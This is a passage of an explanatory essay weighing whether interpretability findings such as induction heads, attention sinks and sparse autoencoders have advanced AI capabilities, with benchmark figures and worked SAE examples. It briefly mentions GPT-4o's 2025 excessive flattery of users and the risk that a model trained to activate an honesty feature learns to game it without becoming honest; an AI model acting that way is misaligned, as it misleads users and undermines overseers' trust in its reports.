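Designing for recall seems to have helped, since H3 closed most of the gap between GSS and the transformer. But only the hybrids, which kept two attention layers, beat the transformer. With the same two attention layers, GSS came within 0.2 points of H3, although it had done barely better than guessing on the induction-head test. Presumably the attention layers could handle recall by themselves, so H3's design added little to the hybrids.

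The hybrid still had a small advantage at larger sizes. With 2.7 billion parameters, it reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. It averaged 56.8% on a set of language-understanding tests, against 54.6% for GPT-Neo and 55.5% for OPT, another transformer. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated 1,240 tokens a second after a prompt of 1,536 tokens, 2.4 times as many as a similar transformer. After a 512-token prompt, it was about 1.5 times as fast as the transformer.

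The speed came mainly from the architecture and new code, not from induction heads. Every state-space model generates text from a fixed-size state, and Fu and colleagues made training faster with FlashConv, code that made better use of graphics chips. Interpretability helped them close a gap in quality, which made it worth using an architecture that already needed less computation on long texts.

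### From H3 to large hybrid models

H3 without attention soon looked weaker. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared it with a transformer that used a more modern design. With about 360 million parameters each, H3 had a perplexity of 10.38 and the transformer 9.44 (lower is better).

They also found that H3 did much worse than the transformer on tokens that completed a fairly rare pair already seen in the text, such as a surname following the same first name for the second time. On these tokens, about 6% of the total, H3's perplexity was 4.81, compared with 1.98 for the transformer. On the rest, it was 11.00, compared with 10.62. Across the state-space and related designs in the study, the repeated pairs accounted for an average of 82% of the gap with the transformer.

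H3 had passed its recall test but was still bad at recall in real text. The test had one question per text and used only a handful of symbols, while real text requires many recalls over varying distances from a large vocabulary. Arora and colleagues wrote a harder test and found that adding a little attention, only where tokens repeated, closed nearly all of the gap with full attention. Designers of later alternatives to attention have also used the harder test.

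Other researchers built on H3 directly. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) replaced H3's state-space layers with long learned filters and found that versions with better recall tended to predict real text better. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) credits H3 with closing most of the gap to attention before anyone had tried the idea behind Mamba, H3's best-known successor.

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) addressed a weakness in earlier state-space models, which process every token by the same fixed rule, so what they remember can't depend on its content. The paper illustrated this with two tasks, including the induction-head task, for which it cited Olsson and colleagues. Mamba lets **B**, **C** and the size of each update depend on the current token, so a model can store a name and ignore the filler around it. It combines this with a simplified version of H3's layer. The 3-billion-parameter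 Mamba model matched transformers twice its size, and Mamba generated text about five times as fast as similar transformers.

This line of research has since reached large models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models built mostly from Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their weights for each token. The models keep a few attention layers to move exact information between distant tokens. This is roughly the design of the H3 hybrid, and it fits Arora and colleagues' explanation of what attention is for.

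*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) scaled the design up to 550 billion parameters. NVIDIA reported similar accuracy to three leading open models and 5.9, 4.8 and 1.6 times their throughput, the number of tokens generated per second on the same hardware. These figures don't isolate the effect of the Mamba layers, because NVIDIA ran its model on different software from the others, the models differ in size, and the closest competitor, Qwen3.5, also replaces most of its attention with a mechanism that needs less compute. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) reported that a hybrid with 120 billion parameters had about twice the throughput of two Qwen models.

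The evidence for H3 is therefore good on all three questions. Its designers used the finding, safety researchers made it, and large models descended from H3 are probably cheaper to run than they would be with attention alone. But it is much less clear that the finding was necessary. Psychologists and computer scientists had studied associative recall for decades, and in 2014 and 2016 other researchers had tested neural networks on versions of the task very like H3's. Fu and colleagues cited the 2016 paper for the task. Olsson and colleagues added a reason to think that it mattered for language.

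Letting the current input control what a network remembers is also an old idea, as Gu and Dao acknowledge. The latest version, *Mamba-3* (2026), credits its improvements to state-space theory. I think research on induction heads saved designers some time, perhaps months, in working out what was wrong, but nobody has measured this.

### The 2023 dispute

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post, presented H3 as a real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. Its author didn't expect H3 or Hyena to make advanced AI arrive much sooner, and doubted that such designs would become the state of the art. But H3 made the author take the risks of publishing more seriously, because it seemed to support the shared-knowledge argument. H3 had also helped prompt an earlier discussion by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan about whether to publish interpretability work.

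One commenter thought H3 should hardly change anyone's mind. He wrote that researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, and as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or survived scaling. But he added that this record gives little reassurance, because one rare finding could have a very large effect.

The Nemotron models are evidence against the idea that nothing from this line of research would work at scale. The prediction about the state of the art has held up better, at least on public evidence. The strongest models in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which disclose little about their architectures, while NVIDIA mainly claims that its Nemotron hybrids are efficient.

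Another commenter replied that interpretability had done just as little for alignment. He thought far more papers had used interpretability to improve capabilities than to improve alignment, and that the capability papers all seemed to rely on Anthropic's work on transformers. He blamed exploratory research, arguing that if capabilities are easier to improve than alignment, people who study networks in general will mostly find things that help capabilities. He wanted researchers to focus on how models represent values.

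One good reply was that narrow projects only help with known problems, while a broad understanding might reveal problems nobody had thought to look for. Another was that capability researchers don't necessarily gain more from a finding just because their job is easier. If there are already many ways to improve a model, one more may add little, while a single workable approach to a hard alignment problem could be very valuable. It would take evidence from more than one case to tell which effect is larger.

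### Attention sinks

Attention sinks have had a clearer effect on recent models than induction heads, but they have little connection to safety research. In 2019, Clark and colleagues studied BERT, an early Google language model, and found that many heads gave most of their attention to the marker that separates sentences. Changing how much attention the marker received hardly affected the output. They suggested that a head attends to the marker when its usual function doesn't apply.

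The mathematics of attention explains why a head needs somewhere to rest. It gives each earlier token a score *s*, and turns the scores into weights:

weight of token *i* = *e*^*s*ᵢ / Σ *e*^*s*ⱼ

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it has to spread its attention over something even when no token is relevant. In most language models, it learns to use the first few tokens, because they are visible to every later token.

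*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2023) showed why this matters in practice. A transformer stores information about every token it has read, so its memory use grows with the text. An obvious way to save memory is to delete the oldest entries. Doing this with Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised perplexity to about 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens along with the most recent 1,020 gave a perplexity of 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered.

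StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens. It ran stably on texts of up to 4 million tokens and was up to 22 times as fast as recomputing the recent text at every step, with about the same perplexity. It reduces computation but doesn't let a model use text it has deleted.

Later designers gave heads a proper place to put unwanted attention. OpenAI's open models from August 2025, gpt-oss, add a learned number *b* for each head:

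weight of token *i* = *e*^*s*ᵢ / (*e*^*b* + Σ *e*^*s*ⱼ)

If three tokens all score 0, the ordinary formula gives each a third of the attention. With the extra term, and *b* set to 3, each gets about 4%, and the other 87% goes to no token. OpenAI's description of the models cites the work on attention sinks, so the designers evidently knew of the finding, but OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a version that lacked the extra term. Xiaomi tested the idea for MiMo-V2-Flash, a December 2025 model in which most layers attend only to the last 128 tokens. Its trial models were less accurate than models with full attention unless they had learned sinks, in which case they did about as well or better.

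Alibaba's Qwen team described a different solution in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025). The model multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token, so it can reduce that output when it isn't useful. The table compares two models with 15 billion parameters.

| | Ordinary attention | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.03 | 5.76 |
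| Broad knowledge test (MMLU) | 58.8% | 60.8% |
| Primary-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 52.9% | 55.3% |
| Average share of attention on the first token | 46.7% | 4.8% |

Adding parameters as extra attention heads or experts helped less. The gated models also trained more stably and performed better when the researchers extended them to longer texts. Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, and the Qwen3.5 models of 2026 both used the gate.

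Qiu and colleagues arrived at the gate mostly by trial and error, comparing about 30 variants, and attributed most of the improvement to properties of the gate other than its removal of sinks. Putting the gate at a different point gave much of the gain in perplexity but left a good deal of the sink in place. Research on sinks helped them understand what they had built and may explain the results on long texts.

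### Registers, retrieval heads and ReFT

A similar problem appeared in vision models. Darcet and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), found that large image models produced extreme activations for about 2% of image patches, usually in plain background areas. These patches held little information about their own part of the image and more about the whole image. The models seemed to be using them as scratch space. When the researchers added a few blank "register" tokens for this purpose, the extreme patches disappeared.

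The gain from registers depended on the task and the model. For Meta's DINOv2, accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%, but success at locating objects without labels rose from 35% to 55% on one test. OpenCLIP got slightly worse at locating objects. Meta kept the registers in DINOv3, a 2025 model with 7 billion parameters, which is large for a vision model.

Retrieval heads are attention heads that copy relevant information from a long prompt into the answer. Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that they make up less than 5% of a model's heads. Without them, models still wrote fluently but missed facts in the prompt and made things up, while removing other heads did much less harm. DuoAttention, published later that year, used this finding to save memory by storing the whole text only for retrieval heads. The other heads get a few initial tokens and the recent text, as in StreamingLLM.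 This cut memory use on long texts by up to 2.55 times in one type of model and 1.67 times in another, with little loss of accuracy. The method lowers the cost of running an existing model but can't make it score higher than it did with full memory.

Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, comes from experiments in which interpretability researchers change a model's activations to find out what they represent. ReFT leaves the model's weights alone and learns a small edit to the activations. In the main version the edit is:

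new activation = *h* + **R**ᵀ(**W***h* + *b* − **R***h*)

The matrix **R** picks out a few directions in the activation *h*. The formula replaces the activation's values along those directions with learned ones, **W***h* + *b*. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024) compared ReFT with LoRA, the standard method for fine-tuning a model by training few parameters, on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. The number of parameters trained was equal to 0.03% of the model's total for ReFT and 0.83% for LoRA. ReFT scored higher on common-sense questions (80.2% against 74.7%) but lower on arithmetic (42.6% against 46.9%). LoRA remains far more common. ReFT is a clear case of interpretability leading to a useful training method, but there is little sign that it has affected leading models.

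### Whose findings were they?

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford and one of ReFT's inventors, uses several of these cases in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* to argue that interpretability has already improved AI. He also makes a broader claim, based partly on attention sinks, that studying attention has led to "fundamental" improvements. The table sorts the cases by who made the original finding.

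| Finding | Who made it | Largest use or test |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Safety researchers at Anthropic | Hybrids with up to 550 billion parameters, by way of H3 and Mamba |
| Attention sinks | Efficiency researchers, mainly at MIT and Meta | Learned sinks in gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash |
| Extreme patches in images | Vision researchers at Meta and Inria | Registers in DINOv3 |
| Retrieval heads | University researchers working on long texts | Memory savings in existing open models |
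| Editing activations to test their meaning | Academic interpretability researchers | ReFT, on models with up to 13 billion parameters |

Of these findings, only induction heads came from a team studying networks for the sake of safety. The others support Potts's claim that looking inside models is useful, but they provide little evidence about the side effects of safety research, because most of that work would have gone ahead even if nobody had worried about AI risk.

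"Fundamental" also seems too strong for much of what came out of the study of attention. StreamingLLM and DuoAttention save memory, and gated attention improves quality, but only modestly. Some of the most important improvements to attention came from engineers who looked at how much data a chip has to move, which doesn't require knowing what any head does. Multi-query attention (2019) lets heads share stored information, and FlashAttention (2022) computes the same result with fewer memory reads and writes.

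Another of Potts's examples is the way transformers keep track of word order. He writes that careful study of transformers and what they learn led researchers to better methods, which helped make very long prompts possible. That is partly right, but the most widely used method, rotary encoding, began with a mathematical requirement that attention should depend on the distance between two tokens, and its inventors didn't need to analyze the inside of a trained model to find it.

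His oldest example fits better. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus made pictures of what each layer of an image classifier responded to, noticed that some filters in the first layers were nearly useless, and changed their size and spacing. The new network performed better than the one they had inspected. Later designs soon replaced it, but this was interpretability in a fairly strict sense, years before the current safety field existed.

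Potts is less positive about safety. He writes that interpretability hasn't come close to making AI safer, and that safety gains so far have mostly come from testing behaviour, adjusting training and building sound software. His example is the version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively in 2025. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it without studying its internals. If he is right about both capabilities and safety, interpretability has so far done more for capabilities. That would worry people who fear that safety research speeds up capabilities, even if safety researchers made few of the findings.

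### What citations and credits leave out

In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach and colleagues tried to measure how often interpretability influences other work, which a few famous cases can't show. They built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers, starting from everything published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing. They also surveyed 138 people in the field and labelled 556 papers by hand.

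Papers on interpretability and analysis were well cited by researchers in other areas and central in the citation graph. Most survey respondents thought the work mattered for progress, and many said they used its findings or vocabulary. The labelled papers included many new methods that drew heavily on interpretability. But the most influential papers from outside the field tended to cite interpretability findings without being driven by them.

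The method has limits. People who value interpretability may be more likely to answer a survey about it. The graph starts from academic conferences on language, so it largely misses unpublished work inside companies, where most large models are built. The method also covers all interpretability and analysis research, most of which had nothing to do with AI safety.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) draw a gloomier conclusion from the same study, which two of them, Mosbach and Mor Geva, had worked on. They write that interpretability's influence is mostly conceptual, and that most citations don't credit it with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. They argue that the field should judge its work by whether it helps people do something outside interpretability, and rate papers by how precisely they specify an action and how well they test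 it.

Their own evidence comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability. For 21.8% of the submitted papers, at least one reviewer complained that the work wasn't actionable enough. This figure is hard to interpret. One reviewer's complaint was enough to count, so some of those papers may have been fine. But the papers were written for a workshop about practical use, so the share would probably be higher in the field as a whole. And a paper that drew no complaints hasn't necessarily changed anything.

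Orgad and colleagues define an action as a decision that people "would not have taken otherwise". This is also the right standard for judging side effects, but credit in a paper is rarely enough to meet it. Orgad and colleagues cite Mamba as a design that induction heads directly influenced. Gu and Dao's paper confirms that the induction-head task was part of their motivation, but we can't tell from it what they would have built without the induction-head research. Authors cite earlier work for many reasons, including to explain a design after they have found it. Influence can also go uncredited, since a company that improves a model with somebody's finding has no obligation to say so.

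The comparison between the H3 and GSS hybrids is more informative than any acknowledgement, because it shows roughly how much the recall-based design added once both models had attention. Few papers include such a test, and even fewer report interpretability ideas that failed. If a hundred teams tried to improve a model with an interpretability finding and three succeeded, the published record might contain only those three. Without a record of the failures, nobody can tell whether interpretability is a better source of new designs than the trial and error that produced most of the old ones.

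## How sparse autoencoders find features, and what is lost

Interpretability researchers usually explain attention heads one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to list the concepts in a layer's activations all at once. Much of the early work on language-model SAEs came from people worried about AI risk, so any capability gains from SAEs count as a side effect of safety research.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

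Reading a layer one neuron at a time works only sometimes, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who sees only that this neuron is active can't tell which of these the input contains.

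One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, spread across many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is plausible because, although a space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Features stored this way overlap slightly, which does little harm if few of them are active at once.

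Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in very small networks that had only two numbers in which to store five features. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

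The pentagon also shows how overlapping features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature with strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) on each neighbour. The network can filter out readings that small. But superposition works only if features that aren't neighbours are rarely active together. When two of them are, each has a reading of only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has a reading of 0.62.

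It is still uncertain whether large language models work this way. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) calls superposition a hypothesis rather than an established fact, partly because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a single neuron is either on or off, and the text contains one of four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next word. The average prediction loss is 0.82 if the neuron responds to only one feature and 0.69 if it responds to two, so training favours a polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Aryaman Arora and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that the circuits in language models are already sparse when described in terms of neurons.

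### Dictionary learning

If features are overlapping directions, researchers can look for them with dictionary learning, a much older method. The aim is to rebuild every data point as a weighted sum of just a few directions from a long list, called the "dictionary". In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field used dictionary learning to break photographs into simple parts, which resembled the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

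Traditional methods search for the best combination separately for each data point, which takes too long for billions of activations. An SAE instead trains a small network, the encoder, to find the combination in one step. A second part, the decoder, adds up the chosen directions:

*z* = ReLU(**E**(*x* − *b*) + *c*)  and  *x̂* = **D***z* + *b*

Training adjusts **E**, **D**, *b* and *c* to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

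loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ)

The symbols mean the following:

- *x* is the activation, a list of *d* numbers, and *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of it.
- *z* is the list of feature strengths. It has *n* entries, where *n* is usually much larger than *d*.
- **E** holds the encoder's weights, and *c* holds one adjustable constant per feature.
- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
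- **D** is the dictionary. Each of its *n* columns is the direction of one feature and has a length of 1.
- *b* is a fixed offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back.
- ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between *x* and *x̂*.
- λ sets the size of the sparsity penalty.

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild activations without separating them into meaningful parts. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long. The penalty adds up the strengths instead of counting the active features because a count doesn't change when an active feature's strength changes slightly, so it would give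 no gradient to train on.

### A worked example

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Let *b* be zero and λ be 0.4. The three directions add up to zero, so there are infinitely many ways to rebuild any activation exactly. The table compares four descriptions of the activation (2, 0).

| Feature strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
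|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.8, 0, 0 | (1.8, 0) | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

The first two descriptions are equally accurate, but the penalty favours the one with a single active feature. The third has the lowest loss. An encoder can find it by using the same three directions as its weights and setting every entry of *c* to −0.2. It multiplies the activation by each direction to get 2, −1 and −1, subtracts 0.2 from each, and replaces the negative results with zero.

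The same encoder does badly when two features are active. If the first has a strength of 2 and the second has a strength of 1, the activation is (1.5, 0.87). The encoder outputs strengths of 1.3, 0 and 0, so it misses the second feature, and the loss is 1.31. A slower search would find strengths of 1.6, 0.6 and 0, with a loss of 1.04. Some of what an SAE loses may therefore be information that its dictionary can represent but its encoder fails to find.

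### Variants and the faults they correct

The best description in the table gives the feature a strength of 1.8, although its true strength is 2. This underestimate, called shrinkage, occurs because slightly lowering the strength reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Researchers have corrected it in several ways.

Gated SAEs use one part of the encoder to decide whether a feature is active and another to estimate its strength, whereas the standard encoder does both together. Training can therefore push some features to switch off without weakening those that stay on. JumpReLU SAEs give each feature a learned threshold and set any strength below it to zero, leaving higher strengths unchanged. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would keep the strength of 2 in full. However, the jump at the threshold gives training no slope to follow, so the researchers have to approximate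 one.

TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths, so there is no λ to tune. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) checked for shrinkage by fixing which features were active and recalculating the best strengths. The strengths tended to rise in standard SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. However, TopK uses the same number of features for a comma as for a difficult technical term. Batch TopK instead limits the total number of features across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more than others.

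None of these variants is best for every purpose. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU has given the most accurate reconstructions for a given number of active features, but that such gains don't reliably make an SAE more useful. Gao and colleagues illustrate why with the extreme case of an SAE with an unlimited dictionary, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own feature. This SAE would explain nothing, because its dictionary would just be a list of the activations.

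### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. They wanted to reduce the risk of AI systems deceiving people, and hoped that a complete list of a model's features might one day help guarantee that the model wouldn't. They trained sparse autoencoders on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in runs that took less than an hour on one graphics chip.

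To test whether the features were understandable, the researchers had GPT-4 read passages where a feature was active and describe what it responded to. A second model used the description to predict where else the feature would be active. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. On average, SAE features scored higher than neurons and than directions found by older statistical methods, though the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. Many individual scores were modest. For example, the first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

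Some features also had the expected effects. One was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" next.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their paper a month later. They studied a model with a single layer and 512 neurons, and trained SAEs of many sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on 8 billion activations. They examined one with 4,096 features in detail and argued that its typical feature was understandable. The model was still tiny, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one.

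In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's main products. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The researchers found features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for sycophantic praise, and some features responded to the same concept in different languages and in images. They could also change the model's output by turning a feature up.

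Gao and colleagues, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, followed in June with an SAE of 16 million features for GPT-4. They had to limit the number of dead features, which take up space in the dictionary but never activate. In Anthropic's largest SAE, only about 12 million of the 34 million features were alive. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in OpenAI's SAEs died. Better initial weights and an extra term in the loss cut this to 7% in the largest one. Many of the features found in GPT-4 still responded to more than one kind of thing.

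By 2026, researchers knew of further problems. Barez and colleagues describe "feature absorption", in which a general feature stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific feature covers them. For example, a feature for words that start with S might not activate on "short" because "short" has its own feature. Anyone using the general feature as a detector would miss that word. The features an SAE finds also depend on its random starting point, and often fewer than half reappear when researchers retrain the same SAE from a different one.

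### The cost of the reconstruction

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect. Researchers can measure what is missing by replacing the real activation at the chosen layer with the reconstruction, *x̂*, running the later layers as usual, and checking how much worse the model predicts text. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at one layer of Pythia-70M, perplexity rose from 25 to 40.

Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered", which compares the damage with the effect of replacing the activation with zeros:

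loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one no better than zeros scores 0%. The SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2%, but Gao and colleagues point out that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score, because replacing a whole layer with zeros raises the loss so much. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and zeros raise it to 12.0. A reconstruction with a loss of 2.18 then scores 98.2%, because it avoids 9.82 of the 10-point increase.

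They preferred to measure the damage by how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss. For GPT-4 with its SAE, this was 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The two figures are compatible because large models improve slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss can undo the gains from most of the training compute. The second figure is more useful for judging effects on capability, but it measures only text prediction and doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities.

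The loss could have several causes. A dictionary may be too small to include rare concepts, and larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more features for an equally accurate reconstruction. The encoder may miss features, as in the worked example. Some of the information may not be a sum of directions, and Barez and colleagues cite several cases of this in language models. Gao and colleagues found that their results fitted a curve on which some error remains however large the SAE becomes. They suggested unstructured noise in the activations might be one reason.

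None of this matters if researchers only read the features, since the model can go on using its real activations. They can also change a feature without paying the full cost. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe an edit that keeps whatever the SAE failed to capture:

new activation = *x* + **D**(*z*′ − *z*)

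Here *z*′ is the edited list of strengths. In the second case of the worked example, the activation was (1.5, 0.87) and the encoder found only the first feature, with a strength of 1.3. Doubling that strength and replacing the activation with the reconstruction would give (2.6, 0), which erases the second feature, whereas the formula gives (2.8, 0.87), which keeps it. If *z*′ equals *z*, the model runs exactly as before. A large edit can still push the activation outside the range the later layers normally receive.

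### Fitting the model to its autoencoder

Most attempts to reduce the harm that inserting an SAE does to a model's predictions have tried to improve the SAE. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the SAE fixed and fine-tuned the model around it with LoRA. For each frozen weight matrix **W**, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, so that **W***x* becomes **W***x* + **AB***x*. A 2,000 by 2,000 matrix **W** contains 4 million weights, while two thin matrices of width 64 contain 256,000 in total. They inserted an SAE and trained the thin matrices to make the model's predictions match those of the original model without it.

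They tested this mainly on Gemma 2, a family of open Google models with a public set of SAEs. Training on 15 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what pretraining uses, closed between 30% and 55% of the gap in loss. Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all the layers after the SAE. Predictions improved on average but got worse for 37% of tokens.

Inserting several SAEs at once multiplies the damage, and the method helped more in that case. With seven SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, adaptation reduced perplexity from about 2,500 to 16.

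The next table gives scores on the MMLU knowledge test for the three sizes of Gemma 2. Each score has a standard error of 0.3 or 0.4 points.

| Model | SAE inserted | SAE inserted, after adaptation | No SAE | No SAE, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 44.2% | 45.8% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| 9B | 64.2% | 65.7% | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| 27B | 70.9% | 71.3% | 72.1% | 72.7% |

Adaptation recovered between a quarter and a third of the points the model lost with the SAE inserted. More surprisingly, the last two columns show that the adapted model sometimes did better than the original once the researchers removed the SAE. Chen and colleagues reasonably highlight this as evidence that their method does no harm. It is weak evidence of a gain in capability, because the 9B model got worse, most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the training only aimed to imitate the original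 model. Repeating the experiment with random noise in place of the SAE's errors would show whether the features contributed to the improvements.

Adaptation also changes the model that researchers set out to explain. That may not matter to someone who plans to use the adapted model, but an auditor of a company's product needs to understand the version customers use. Features from an altered copy are less direct evidence about that version.

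### Five routes from features to performance

Putting an SAE inside a model initially makes the model worse, so any gain in performance has to come from how people use the features. This could happen in five main ways, and the table lists the simpler method that each would need to beat for its gain to count.

| Route | How features could help | What it would need to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an error | A feature is active when an answer is likely to be wrong, so the system tries again or declines to answer | A probe trained on the raw activations with the same labels, or the model's own stated confidence |
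| Steering | Turning a feature up or down makes the model reason or behave better | A good prompt, ordinary fine-tuning, or a steering vector made without an SAE |
| Choosing training data | Features show which examples are relevant, or which concepts the data lacks | Random selection and standard quality filters, with the cost of the SAE included |
| Supplying a reward | Reinforcement learning rewards answers that activate a desirable feature | A reward model trained on the same human judgements, or an automatic check of the answer |
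| Guiding design | Features reveal a weakness, and engineers change the architecture or training method | The best design that engineers reach by trial and error with the same effort |

The routes lead to different kinds of gain. Steering could raise an existing model's score with almost no extra compute. Better data could make training cheaper without raising the best score reached so far. Detecting an error doesn't improve accuracy unless the system also has a better answer to give. If it can only decline to answer, the product becomes more trustworthy, but the model gives no more correct answers than before.

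A feature may be a good sign of honesty in an ordinary model, but training that rewards the feature may teach the model to activate it without becoming more honest. A test on ordinary text would not reveal this, so researchers would have to train the model with this reward for a long time and then measure its honesty in some other way.

Guiding design is the hardest route to test, because a feature can influence a design that contains no SAE. A test as fair as the comparison between the H3 and GSS hybrids would need two teams with equal budgets, only one of which could look at the features.

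For the other routes, a fair comparison mostly means giving both methods the same information. If researchers use 1,000 labelled examples to pick the best of 16 million features, the probe should get the same examples. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is already known. They think an SAE is more worthwhile for exploring a model or studying many different questions about it.

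An SAE can reveal a cause of errors that nobody had thought to label, which a probe can't do. Once engineers know about that cause, they can label examples of it, train a probe that takes little compute, and stop using the SAE. A comparison of the finished detectors would then leave out the SAE's role in discovering the cause.

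## Tests of sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

The most direct way to test an SAE is to compare it with simpler methods on a task they can also do. Researchers have mostly used two such tasks: detecting a known concept in a model's activations and steering a model towards one.

### Detecting concepts with labelled examples

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets of texts, each labelled with the answer to a yes-or-no question. The questions include whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a passage. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B, recorded the activation at the last token, and trained probes to predict the answer from it. They repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

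To build the SAE probes, the researchers passed each activation through an SAE, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a classifier on those features alone. The five baselines used the raw activations. The simplest was logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and turns the total into a probability. The other four were logistic regression on compressed activations, a nearest-neighbour method, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

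Each probe's score was its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen "yes" example a higher probability than a randomly chosen "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Someone who trains probes on dozens of SAEs and reports the best test score will sometimes beat the baseline by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues asked how much someone who already had the five baselines would gain from SAE probes. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation examples and recorded its AUC on separate test examples, once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

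With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe was the best option in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets. But average test performance was slightly lower with SAE probes available than without them, so some of those 14 probes must have looked better in validation than they were. The researchers had expected little benefit in these easy conditions. They thought SAEs would help when data was poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. The table shows the four difficult conditions they tried.

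| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | As few as 2 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | "Yes" examples made up between 5% and 95% of the data | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels were flipped | SAE probe no better on average than logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Test texts were translated or otherwise altered, on eight datasets | SAE probes often worse than logistic regression |

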